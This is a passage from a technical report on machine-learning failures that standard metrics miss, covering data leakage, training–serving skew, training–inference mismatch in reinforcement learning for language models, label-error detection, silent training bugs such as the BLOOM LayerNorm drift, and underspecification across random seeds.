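The threshold of 10 points suits some datasets better than others. With 50 validation rows and a true accuracy of 80% on both sets, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points in about one check out of nine, and a run of many epochs includes many checks. With 5,000 rows, this would almost never happen. The flag can also miss severe overfitting when one outcome is rare. If 3% of borrowers default, a model that has memorised every defaulter in the training set but recognises none in the validation set can score 100% on the first and 97% on the second. Comparing recall on defaulters between the two sets would reveal the problem.

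Leakage is harder to catch because it makes the validation results look good too. It occurs when training uses information that won't be available when the model makes predictions. Suppose the loan table includes the number of reminder letters the bank has sent each borrower. Defaulters get many letters, so the model can use this column to predict default almost perfectly on both training and held-out rows. New applicants have had no letters, so the released model rates them all as safe.

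Leakage can come from how the rows are split as well as from the columns. If a borrower has taken out five loans and a random split puts three in the training set and two in the test set, the model may do well on those two by recognising the borrower. A hospital that splits its scans at random can have the same problem with patients who have had several scans.

The gap flag stays off in both cases, so developers have to look at where the data came from. For each column, they can check when the bank filled it in, and drop it if that was after the loan was granted. They can also train a model on one column at a time. If a model trained only on reminder letters does nearly as well as one trained on the full table, they should find out why. For leaking rows, they can keep all of a borrower's loans on the same side of the split, or train on older loans and test on newer ones. If accuracy is much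 lower than with a random split, that suggests leakage, although with the split by date it could also mean that borrowers have changed.

### When the released program computes something else

Some parts of a neural network work differently in training and in use. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's values to zero at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Batch normalisation rescales each value using the mean and spread of the current batch of rows. When the model is in use, the software should turn dropout off and rescale with fixed averages of the mean and spread saved from training. In some libraries the developer has to make this switch with a line of code, and there may be no error if the line is missing.

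If dropout stays on during scoring, the same application gets a different score each time. If batch normalisation stays in training mode, an applicant's score depends on who else is in the batch. In a batch of two, for example, two different values are always rescaled to −1 and +1, whether they were 10 and 11 or 10 and 500. Scoring one application repeatedly, in several different batches, will expose either fault. Validation results in the log can also look better than training results because dropout is on only for the training results, but this difference is harmless. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, note that modern large language models typically have neither dropout nor batch normalisation.

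Preprocessing is a more common source of trouble. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) defines training–serving skew as a difference between the feature values a model received in training and those it receives in production. The geologists' unscaled gamma-ray reading was an example. Such skew often occurs because one team writes the training code and another writes the app.

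In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) introduced preprocessing faults one at a time in image classifiers on phones and measured the effect on accuracy. Using a different method to shrink the image changed accuracy by 1–3%. Swapping the red and blue channels lowered it by 7–19%, and turning the image by 90 degrees lowered it by 21–39%. Putting pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, when the network expected −1 to 1, lowered accuracy by up to 20%. On the wrong scale, black is 0, which the network treats as mid-grey, so the picture looks washed out but is still partly recognisable. None of these faults raises an error. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that accuracy also drops when the software that decodes JPEG files differs from the software used in training.

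To find such faults, Qiu and colleagues recorded the phone's intermediate results, ran the same images through a reference version of the training pipeline, and compared the two layer by layer. A difference at the network's input points to preprocessing, while one that first appears at a later layer points to the code for that layer. In a compressed version of one network, which gave invalid or constant outputs on the phone, the difference rose sharply at the second layer, where the phone's optimised code had a bug. Developers needed fewer than 15 lines of code to use the tool, but they also needed a correct reference pipeline, which app developers often lack.

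Language models have their own form of preprocessing, the chat template, which turns a conversation into a single string with markers for each speaker. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two language models, a difference as small as a missing newline or a trailing space between the training and production templates can significantly degrade a model. To catch such differences, the developers format the conversation with the production template after every generation step in training and require the result to match the stored text exactly.

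A team can also prevent skew by having training and production call the same code. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends this over trying to eliminate skew through testing. But shared code does not guarantee identical inputs. If the live system reads a customer's account balance from an hour-old copy, the model will receive a different number from the one in the historical table.

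### Two probabilities for the same word

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more probable and those in the worse answers less probable. To save time, most teams use an inference engine such as vLLM to write the answers and a separate training engine to recompute the probabilities and update the weights. Both engines load the same weights, but they round and order their calculations differently, so they give the same token different probabilities. Researchers have paid close attention to this mismatch since 2025.

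Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) described the problem and found tokens to which one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. This mismatch biases the gradient, which is calculated as if the training engine had generated the answers, although the inference engine generated them. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, point out a further problem they call the deployment gap. Training improves the model as the training engine computes it, but users get the model as the inference engine computes it.

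The mismatch is usually small on average. Ma and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through both engines and estimated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. It was 0.0006 for an ordinary model with 8 billion weights and 0.0015 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. When two sub-networks are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks. For 94% of tokens, the two engines picked different sub-networks in at least one layer. In one training run that later collapsed, the engines' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two for more than 10% of tokens.

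A collapse could have other causes, such as a bad learning rate. To isolate the effect of mismatch between the training and inference engines, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The researchers trained a model with 30 billion weights twice, changing only the inference engine. With vLLM, the score on a set of competition problems reached 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. With VeXact, it rose to 0.534. In another test, on a smaller model, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the one intended in the training step, compared with none under VeXact.

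The usual logs did not always show the problem. In one run with the smaller model, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the logged KL divergence stayed close to that of the healthy run. This KL divergence compared the training engine's new probabilities with its old ones, so it did not measure the difference between the engines. In a second variant, the reward fell to about 0.4 without comparable spikes in the loss.

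The direct test is to pass the same text through the training and inference engines, with the same weights, and compare the probabilities token by token. The Swift training framework's documentation page *training inference mismatch* describes an option that logs these comparisons without altering training. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before every collapse they observed, so a growing mismatch may be an early warning.

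Some remedies adjust for the mismatch without removing it. Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its training probability to its inference probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 in training and 0.1 in inference has a ratio of 5. A few huge ratios can dominate an update, so *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* uses truncated importance sampling, which limits the ratio to a fixed maximum such as 2. IcePop, a related method, ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range.

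Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fixed limit on the probability ratio treats unequal disagreements alike. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 have a ratio of 1.5, and so do 0.99 and 0.66, but the odds differ by a factor of 1.7 in the first pair and 51 in the second. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, sets the limit at 1 + 2.3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's training probability. The limit is about 2.2 when *p* is 0.5 and 1.2 when *p* is 0.9.

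Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. Qi and colleagues switched the number format from BF16 to FP16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps more significant digits and covers a smaller range. The switch made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. On 1,460 maths problems that the model could already solve some of the time, the uncorrected BF16 runs peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the training framework, and then collapsed, while FP16 reached about 99%.

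Yu and colleagues compared these remedies on three mixture-of-experts models. The figures are average accuracies on five maths tests, over three training runs each:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
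| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

FP16 made almost no difference here. The uncorrected runs still finished above their starting scores, so there was probably little collapse for it to prevent. More precise numbers also cannot ensure that the training and inference engines pick the same sub-networks. Ma and colleagues addressed this by recording the inference engine's choices and reusing them in training, which halved the KL divergence and slowed training by 3.45%. In one comparison, the run without this method collapsed at step 60 with a best average of 62.2%, while the run with it was still stable at step 180 and reached 71.8%.

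The latest results suggest that the training and inference engines don't need to match completely. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) compared two ways of running the same model. Compiled software merges several operations and rounds at the end, while "eager" software rounds after each one. Training was stable when both engines used the same mode and collapsed when the modes differed. Changing where the training engine rounds in just the calculation that encodes each token's position prevented the collapse in all four models tested, and added at most about 2% to the training computation.

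Yet this change reduced the KL divergence by only 3% to 22% in the three models where Ke and colleagues measured it with the weights fixed. A single threshold on the average mismatch would therefore have trouble separating safe runs from those that will fail, and tracking how the mismatch grows seems more promising. Most of these experiments used open models from the Qwen family on maths problems, so the figures may differ for other models or tasks.

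### Examples that disagree with their labels

The average loss can also hide individual rows where the model's prediction and the label strongly disagree. If the model gives a borrower a 2% chance of default and the label is default, that row has a loss of 3.9, compared with 0.02 if the label were repayment. The borrower may have had bad luck, the model may be wrong about this kind of applicant, or the label may be wrong. Checking the rows with the highest loss is therefore an easy way to find label errors.

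Using high loss to find wrong labels works badly on rows the model has memorised, because training has already lowered their loss even where the label is wrong. Developers can avoid this by splitting the data into, say, five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes confident learning, a popular method that normally uses such predictions. It sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on rows with that label. If the average for rows labelled "default" is 0.6, a row labelled "repaid" with a default probability of 0.7 counts as a likely error. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) explains another method, which subtracts the model's highest score for any other class from its score for the recorded class and averages the result over the course of training. A low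 average suggests a wrong label.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) is an unusually good test of these methods because reviewers had checked every label in a set of 40,000 scanned pages and judged 11.8% of them wrong or doubtful. Confident learning put that share between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on the model, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. The simplest rule, which flags every page where the prediction differs from the label, found between 23.5% and 38.4% of them.

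The simple rule's precision was between 38.3% and 53.3%, so around half of its alarms or more were false. These figures imply that it flagged between about 3% and 8% of the correct labels. A person checking the flagged pages would find a bad label on one page in every two or three, compared with about one in eight or nine when picking pages at random. The rule is therefore useful for cleaning data, but it gives a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong, and a short list of alarms does not mean the labels are good.

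*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also found, on medical images, that confident learning favours precision but significantly reduces recall. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that calibrating the model first helps. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) presents an audit that needs only the finished model. It took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning needed four more training runs and about 23 minutes on a GPU. The audit was also better at separating right labels from wrong ones when the errors favoured particular classes. Ranking by plain loss needed even less computation but was less accurate.

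All these methods depend on the model having learned the right pattern from the other rows. They would miss the bank's premature labels, because the model has learned to predict those labels. In some fields there may be no clear right answer. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* cites nearly 25% disagreement between radiologists on certain tasks.

### What the training log leaves out

An ordinary training log is enough to show overfitting, or a validation loss that rises while accuracy holds steady. If it records the loss for each row, it can also help developers find suspicious labels. But the log covers only the training program, and so does a held-out test that uses the same program. To find a fault in the released program, developers have to run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

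*Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unusual ship movements, includes a drill with a fault of this kind planted in the code that encodes features for live use. The candidate model ranked cases perfectly on the held-out test. The next check compared its outputs on the two paths, allowing a difference of up to 0.05, and found an average difference of 0.61. In another drill, a candidate without this fault showed an average difference of 0.009. The developers had built the artificial data so that the model would pass the held-out test, so the drill shows that the test can miss such a fault, but not how common such faults are.

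The comparison has to start from raw inputs, such as the application form or the original photo. If it starts from data the training code has already processed, it skips the step where the fault is likely to be. Some teams use a shadow deployment, in which the new model receives live requests and records its answers, but nobody acts on them. This also catches stale data and unexpected formats that a saved test set may not contain.

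The training program and the released program can agree and both be wrong. With the reminder letters in the table, both would give every new applicant the same low risk of default.

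## Training errors that leave the loss curve normal

Comparing the training program with the released one will not expose a mistake in training, because both programs use the weights that training produced. A silent training error is such a mistake that raises no exception and leaves the loss curve looking normal. One affected BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the training ran from March to July 2022 and took about a million hours of processor time. For 10 days, copies of some weights that should have been identical drifted apart without anyone noticing.

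### Why the loss did not show the drift

BLOOM was too large to fit on one GPU, so its team used tensor parallelism, which splits a layer across several GPUs. The LayerNorm layers, which rescale the values passing between the larger layers, were too small to be worth splitting, so each GPU kept a full copy, and these copies had to stay identical.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient-clipping bug in the training library DeepSpeed that made different GPUs' copies of the same unsplit layers diverge. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, so that one odd batch cannot move the weights too far. For the unsplit layers, DeepSpeed clipped the gradient only on the first GPU. If a gradient was four times the limit, the first GPU used a quarter of it and the others used all of it.

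The program computed the loss with the drifted copies in place. Each GPU used its own copy to prepare the input for its piece of the next layer, so the team was in effect training a slightly different network, with separate LayerNorm weights for each piece. Such a network can learn well, but merging the pieces into a single file causes problems because the file holds only one copy of the LayerNorm weights. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, merging raised the validation loss by 1.14% after 2,000 steps and by 3.05% after 4,000.

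BLOOM's developers found the drift by luck while investigating another error, before anyone had used the merged model. Ten days on the project's 384 GPUs is about 92,000 GPU-hours. Jiang and colleagues write that merging the weights and limiting the damage took 9 more days, but elsewhere in the paper they give 12 days for diagnosis and repair.

A developer on the project, thomasw21 (2022), wrote a workaround that averaged the LayerNorm copies on every pass until the team could fix the stored 32-bit weights. The routine that summed the copies also overwrote its input, so the code duplicates the weights first. Otherwise, every pass would have replaced the stored weights with the sum across all the GPUs.

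A simple check would have caught the original bug by comparing the copies every few hundred steps and stopping training if they differed. But somebody has to think of the check and know which layers have copies.

### Where silent errors come from

Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes, 70 from GitHub issues, 16 from discussion forums and 2 from industrial reports. The developers' own code and the training framework each caused 32% of the errors. Mathematical routines and hardware each caused 12%, compilers 8% and other things 4%.

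In one case, the program enlarged its training images to 1,024 pixels a side instead of the 224 the developer wanted, giving each image about 21 times as many pixels. The loss and accuracy still changed normally, and the main symptom was slow training. In another case, the developer created the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights, and then changed the model, so the optimiser still held weights that the model no longer used.

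These percentages cover only errors that people noticed, diagnosed and wrote up. Hardware faults are hard to diagnose, so their real share could be larger. The researchers use "silent" more loosely than this report does, since their collection includes some runs where the model visibly stopped learning.

### Learning rules from correct runs

A training invariant is a rule that should hold at every step of a correct training run, such as "all copies of this weight are identical". Writing these rules by hand for every library and new version would take too long, so Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which infers them from working programs.

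A training program that fails to reset its gradients can still produce a normal-looking loss curve. Libraries such as PyTorch add each new gradient to the one already in memory, so the program has to reset the total to zero before the next step. Without the reset, a weight with successive gradients of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 gets updates based on 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the third update moves it the wrong way. The loss may still fall for a while, because old gradients often point in roughly the right direction.

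TrainCheck would deal with this in four steps:

1. It records correct runs, for example of a library's official tutorials. It wraps the library's functions so that each call leaves a line in a log, along with any change to the weights or gradients. For large arrays it stores only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the array changes. The log for each training step here would show a reset, a gradient calculation and a weight update, in that order.
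2. It proposes rules by filling in templates. One template requires certain calls to happen in a fixed order, which gives "reset the gradients before calculating new ones". Another requires one event to happen during another, which gives "a reset must change the stored gradients to zero or remove them". Others require two variables to match, a function's arguments to stay the same (or to differ) between calls, or its output to meet some constraint.
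3. It looks for the conditions under which each rule holds. Some programs deliberately add up gradients from several small batches before they update the weights, and the rule about resets would be wrong for them. TrainCheck sorts the recorded examples into those that fit the rule and those that break it, then searches for a property that separates the two groups. If it finds none, it drops the rule.
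4. It checks the new run, recording only what the rules need. When the faulty program calculates a gradient without a reset, TrainCheck reports the broken rule and the relevant part of the log.

Detecting the BLOOM bug depended on the search for conditions. In a small correct run, most pairs of weights on different GPUs differ because they are pieces of split layers. Only one comparison matched for every 38 that did not, so a method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded the rule that weights match across GPUs. TrainCheck found that the weights always matched if the library had marked the layer as unsplit. It needed just two GPUs to infer this. Because it compares hashes, it raises an alarm even if a single number differs by 0.00000001.

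The reset can be missing even when a developer's own training program is correct, because the library it uses may skip it. Tanaka, in *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0*, fixed this error in DeepSpeed, which skipped the reset under one combination of settings. Under the same settings, DeepSpeed also divided the gradients by 65,536 to undo a scaling of the loss that had never happened.

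### TrainCheck compared with monitoring the loss

To test the tool, Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, 6 from their study and 14 new ones. They ran several simpler detectors on the same errors. One looked for spikes in the loss or accuracy, another checked whether either had stopped improving, and a third applied standard anomaly-detection algorithms to the same curves. They also tried PyTea and NeuRI, which check the shapes of arrays. Finally, they ran the repaired version of each program to check for false alarms.

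| Detector | What it monitors | Errors found (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| TrainCheck | Function calls, weights and gradients | 18 |
| Spike, trend and anomaly detectors together | Loss, accuracy and gradient size | 2 |
| PyTea and NeuRI | Array shapes | 1 |

TrainCheck caught all 18 errors within one training step of the fault taking effect, and its reports identified the exact cause of 10. The two errors that showed up in the curves were extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning, and finding them from the curves took four full passes through the data.

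One of the two errors TrainCheck missed made a program stop training too early because it had miscalculated the total number of steps. TrainCheck does not track ordinary Python numbers, as this would slow the program too much. The other error was in the function that saves the model, which left out some of the weights. A developer can easily check for both by hand, by comparing the number of steps completed with the number requested and by reloading a saved model to see if it matches the one in memory.

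The comparison somewhat favors TrainCheck. The researchers looked for silent errors, so detectors that watch the loss were bound to do badly, and they designed the templates after studying errors like these. Loss monitoring is still useful for faults that show up in the loss. During the training of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, the loss stayed flat for seven days before a developer noticed, and a one-line trend rule could have flagged the problem much sooner.

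TrainCheck is also a rule-based method. Its rules are simple and exact, and they need no statistics. They work better than a threshold on the loss because they apply to the individual operations of a training step, which usually have a definite right answer. For example, the gradients should be zero after a reset. Nobody knows what the loss should be at step 5,000, so a classifier trained on loss curves would have the same difficulty as the threshold.

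Learned rules can be wrong when a new program does something unfamiliar. On 63 programs with no known bugs, the researchers measured a false-positive rate below 5% when the rules were learned from two or three example programs, and below 2% with five or six. This rate appears to be the share of rules that raised a false alarm. If so, 100 rules at 2% would give a developer about two false alarms to check for each run with no bugs.

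False alarms tend to come in recognisable groups. Using rules from a single example, TrainCheck reported 100 violations in a program whose optimiser held the wrong weights. Of these, 52 were real signs of the fault. Another 26 were for a missing function that this type of model does not use, and a developer could dismiss them together.

The number of errors TrainCheck finds depends on which example programs its rules come from. Of the 18 errors it could detect, rules from two earlier runs of the same program with different settings caught 91% on average. Rules from two similar programs caught 82%, and rules from five randomly chosen tutorials caught 76%. One error involved a feature that appeared in only one of the 15 available tutorials, so rules from randomly chosen tutorials would usually miss it.

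Checking 100 rules with TrainCheck typically slowed training by less than 2%, although very small networks took up to 1.6 times as long. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours, but a team does this before training starts. More seriously, TrainCheck interferes with the compilers that many teams use to speed up PyTorch. It also cannot monitor what happens inside routines written in languages other than Python.

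### Comparing a run with a trusted reference

Developers can find a fault even when the loss curve looks normal if they know the exact values it should contain. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) uses this method on its own version of a training framework, which took in 46 updates from the original project in seven weeks. After each update, the team trains for 50 steps, using the same data and random numbers each time. The loss, gradient size and peak memory must all match the earlier run exactly. If any of them differs, the team searches for the change responsible.

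This check is simple and detects differences far too small to see on a graph. But it also flags harmless changes in the order of addition, and it misses any fault that was already in the earlier run, so it would have missed BLOOM's clipping bug if that run had the same bug.

The reference has to come from somewhere else to avoid inheriting faults in this way. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that compares each part of a training run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. For example, the system checks how the program formats conversations against the model developer's official template, and compares gradients with those from the model's original code. Wen and colleagues point out that when a framework first supports a new model, all of its runs share the same new code, so rules learned from those runs could miss a fault in that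 code.

For gradients, the system trains the first few layers for one step and calculates

*s* = ‖*g* − *g*ref‖ / ‖*g*ref‖,

where *g* is the gradient from the framework, *g*ref is the gradient from the original code, and the bars stand for length. If a gradient is eight times too large, *s* is 7. Some difference is normal because of rounding, so the researchers measure how much *s* varies between two identical runs, and between 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the original code. The check fails if *s* is more than four times the larger of these. In a review of three models on three frameworks, sound runs reached at most 3.44 times this noise level and steps that failed because of a known defect were at least 4.35 times above it. The limit of 4 works here, but not by a wide margin.

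In September and October 2026, the team tested five new models on three frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Comparisons with a reference were the first to find 29 of the silent problems, and checks on whole training runs were the first to find one. This count favors the comparisons because some of them ran earlier than most of the whole-run checks. A fairer figure is that at least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that had passed their whole-run checks.

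Some errors that did not show in the loss curve would have ruined the finished model. One framework left the token that ends a reply out of the training loss, so the model was not learning when to stop. Another program stored weights in a 16-bit format and used a learning rate of 0.000005. As a result, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000005 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged after rounding.

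Sometimes the loss did show the error. One framework swapped the rows and columns of a set of matrices when it loaded gpt-oss-20b, a model with 20 billion weights. The matrices were square, so their shapes were still right, and the loss fell steadily during training. But it started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. The whole-run check passed because it tested only whether training was stable. Comparing the first loss with the expected value would have caught the mistake immediately.

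### Proving that a distributed plan is correct

Splitting training across GPUs causes many silent errors. Ordinary testing has trouble catching them because rounding makes even correct programs give slightly different results. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 such bugs in the training library Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. The paper's system tries to prove that the split calculation is mathematically the same as the original.

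Suppose one GPU can calculate 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26. Two GPUs can split the work by calculating 6 and 20, then exchanging and adding their results. If the exchange is missing, one GPU continues with 6 and the other with 20. A test would find this error by comparing numbers. TrainVerify uses symbols instead, and checks that *ac* + *bd* on one GPU equals the combined result from two for any values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Because the algebra is exact, rounding does not affect the check.

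More generally, if *f* is the model as written for a single device and *g* is the distributed version, the aim is to prove that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*. TrainVerify represents both as graphs of operations and arrays. It then divides the graphs into stages, proves that each stage is equivalent in the two versions, and joins the proofs. A matrix in a large model has too many entries to give each one a symbol, so TrainVerify uses much smaller matrices with the same structure. Lu and colleagues proved that the results also hold at full size.

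Researchers have verified training plans for language models as large as Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. Verifying the largest took up to half a day, which is short compared with weeks of training. The plans cover the weight updates as well as the model's calculations, so in principle the proof would fail if a plan clipped gradients on only one GPU.

TrainVerify's proof covers the plan, but not the software and hardware that carry it out. A compiler, a low-level GPU routine or the communication system can still introduce errors, and rounding can cause problems that exact algebra ignores. TrainVerify also assumes the single-device model is correct, so it won't catch a wrong formula that the distributed version copies from that model.

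### Processors that miscalculate

A defective processor can return a wrong result without raising an exception, a problem known as silent data corruption. A few values can occasionally be wrong by large factors, in a pattern that varies between machines. Within one training step, the resulting error in the gradient is small compared with the gradient. Over many steps, the weights drift towards a different solution, while the training loss stays close to that on a healthy machine.

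A training error that leads to a different solution doesn't necessarily make the model worse, since ordinary rounding differences can also change the solution that training reaches. It is hard to tell from the loss whether the error matters.

Comparing copies of the weights catches only some of these faults. Suppose four GPUs train a model together. Each calculates a gradient from its own share of the data, they average the four gradients, and each updates its own copy of the model. If one GPU miscalculates its gradient, all four apply the same wrong update and the copies still match. The copies differ only if a GPU makes a mistake after the averaging.

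A more direct test is to run the same calculation on two machines and compare the results bit by bit. This works only if the software always adds numbers in the same order. It also doubles the computation it covers, so it is better suited to testing each machine before a long run than to checking every step.

### Evaluation blindness and the TRL bug

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a system as blind to a failure if its measurements look the same as a healthy system's and no other signal reveals the difference. The blindness is incidental if a suitable measurement exists but nobody has put it in place, and structural if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure. BLOOM's drifting weights are an incidental case, because comparing the copies would have exposed the drift.

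Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning. During this training, a penalty keeps the model close to a reference model. An optional correction multiplies each token's penalty by an importance-sampling ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated the answer. In one setting, TRL used a single average ratio for every token in an answer, but according to Bajaj it should have used each token's own ratio.

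Suppose an answer has three tokens with penalties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 and ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. With separate ratios, the total penalty is 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.95. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1, so with a shared ratio the total is 0.6. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* defines the ratio for a whole answer as a geometric mean. Bajaj instead describes an arithmetic mean and divides by the reference model's probability.

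Bajaj writes that the loss, rewards and benchmark scores all looked normal, and that a contributor found the bug by comparing the code with the specification for DeepSeek-V3. This is plausible, but the case study includes no measurements from an affected run. It also overstates the number of runs at risk by counting every run that used ratios for whole answers. The bug affects a run only if the optional correction is on and the penalty has a nonzero weight. Hugging Face's recommended settings for this kind of training give the penalty zero weight.

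A developer could have logged the ratio that multiplied each token's penalty and seen that it was the same throughout an answer. Bajaj lists an audit of these ratios as a way to detect the bug, despite making the stronger claim that no measurement during training could have revealed it without an external specification. The ratios were available at every step, so the blindness was incidental by Bajaj's own definition. The developer would still have needed to know that the ratios were supposed to differ. A tool such as TrainCheck would have treated the shared ratio as normal if it had learned its rules from TRL's own runs.

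Comparing two implementations can reveal that they disagree, but it doesn't show which formula was intended. Liger-Kernel, a library of faster training routines, used a separate ratio for each token, while TRL used one shared ratio. Liger-Kernel's existing test missed the mismatch because its reference calculation also used separate ratios. When the developers noticed the difference, they treated TRL as correct and changed their own code to match.

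A related fault was much easier to see. In early 2026, Liger-Kernel could not apply another importance-sampling correction that TRL was using, and its gradients were about 100 times larger than those from TRL's ordinary code. Training logs normally record gradient size, so running the same training step through both versions was enough to expose the problem.

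## Models that score equally but behave differently

A team can remove every fault from its training code and still get a different model each time it trains. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the rows in a random order. Both depend on the random seed, a number the program uses to generate its random choices. Suppose the bank trains its loan model with two seeds, and each model classifies 90% of held-out applicants correctly. The test gives the bank no reason to prefer either model, but they may treat a particular applicant, or a whole group of applicants, differently.

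D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with similar risk on the training distribution. The pipeline is the whole procedure that produces a model, including the data and settings, and a predictor is a model it produces. Risk is the average loss on cases from the same source as the training data:

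*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)],

where *f* is the predictor, ℓ is the loss on one case, and E stands for the average over cases with inputs *X* and labels *Y*. Developers estimate the risk with a held-out test, so that test cannot separate predictors whose risk is the same.

The paper's simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* that a patient stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and *D* is 2. Infections double about every three and a half days in both cases, so both fit the early data equally well. At the peak, though, about 30% of the population is infected at once if *D* is 10, and less than 5% if *D* is 2. When D'Amour and colleagues simulated this, the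 forecast depended on the value of *D* at which the fitting program happened to start its search. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using other evidence, such as how long the virus persists in patients.

### Underspecified and structural failures

Some models fail after release because the training data rewards the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which could be based on things the photo did not show, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on the held-out photos. In a structural failure like this, every well-fitted model goes wrong in the same way, so retraining with a new seed does not help. The bank's premature labels also cause a structural failure, because a model that rated online borrowers correctly would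 score worse on the bank's own test.

A failure is underspecified when a model with the right behaviour would score just as well on the held-out test as the faulty one. The pipeline may return either, so models from identical training runs can fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

The two kinds of failure need different repairs. To fix a structural failure, developers need different data or labels, and they may have to accept a lower score on the old test. If the failure comes from underspecification, they can add a requirement that rules out the unacceptable models, which need not reduce held-out accuracy.

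D'Amour and colleagues argue from four premises:

1. A released model needs some behaviour that the held-out test does not measure, such as working with a new type of camera.
2. The pipeline could return many models with nearly the same held-out score.
3. These models differ in the behaviour that matters after release.
4. The pipeline selects a model only by its performance on the training distribution, so incidental choices such as the seed can settle which one it returns.

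If all four conditions hold, a model can score well on held-out data and still lack the required behaviour, even when the same pipeline could have returned a model that has it. Researchers already knew that large networks can fit the same data in many ways, but they knew much less about whether the resulting models differ in ways that matter in practice.

Theory suggests that models with equal scores can behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple kind of network in the infinite-width limit, comparing two versions that differed only in their random first-layer weights. The two had indistinguishable risk, but a small shift in the inputs, designed against one of them, roughly tripled its error and hardly affected the other. Such a carefully designed shift is unlikely to occur by accident, so evidence of practical harm has to come from experiments.

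### Stress tests and retraining

A stress test is an evaluation on inputs designed to probe a required behaviour that ordinary test data does not check. D'Amour and colleagues use three types:

- A **stratified** test divides ordinary test data into groups and compares the model's performance between them. The bank could compare its accuracy for applicants under and over 30.
- A **shifted** test measures performance on data that differs from the training data in a chosen way, such as photos with simulated snow or applications from a region where the bank has never lent.
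- A **contrastive** test changes something about an individual case and compares the outputs before and after. The bank could change only the first name on each application.

Contrastive tests can expose problems that an average hides. If changing applicants' names turns 50 rejections into approvals and 50 approvals into rejections, the approval rate stays the same, but comparing each application with its altered copy reveals all 100 changes.

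To find out whether a pipeline is underspecified, D'Amour and colleagues train it several times, changing only the seed or another small choice. They confirm that the models have nearly equal held-out scores, then run the stress tests. If the scores vary much more on a stress test than on the held-out test, the pipeline does not determine the behaviour that stress test measures. They also check whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score, because if it did, the team could pick the model with the best held-out score.

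### The experiments of 2020

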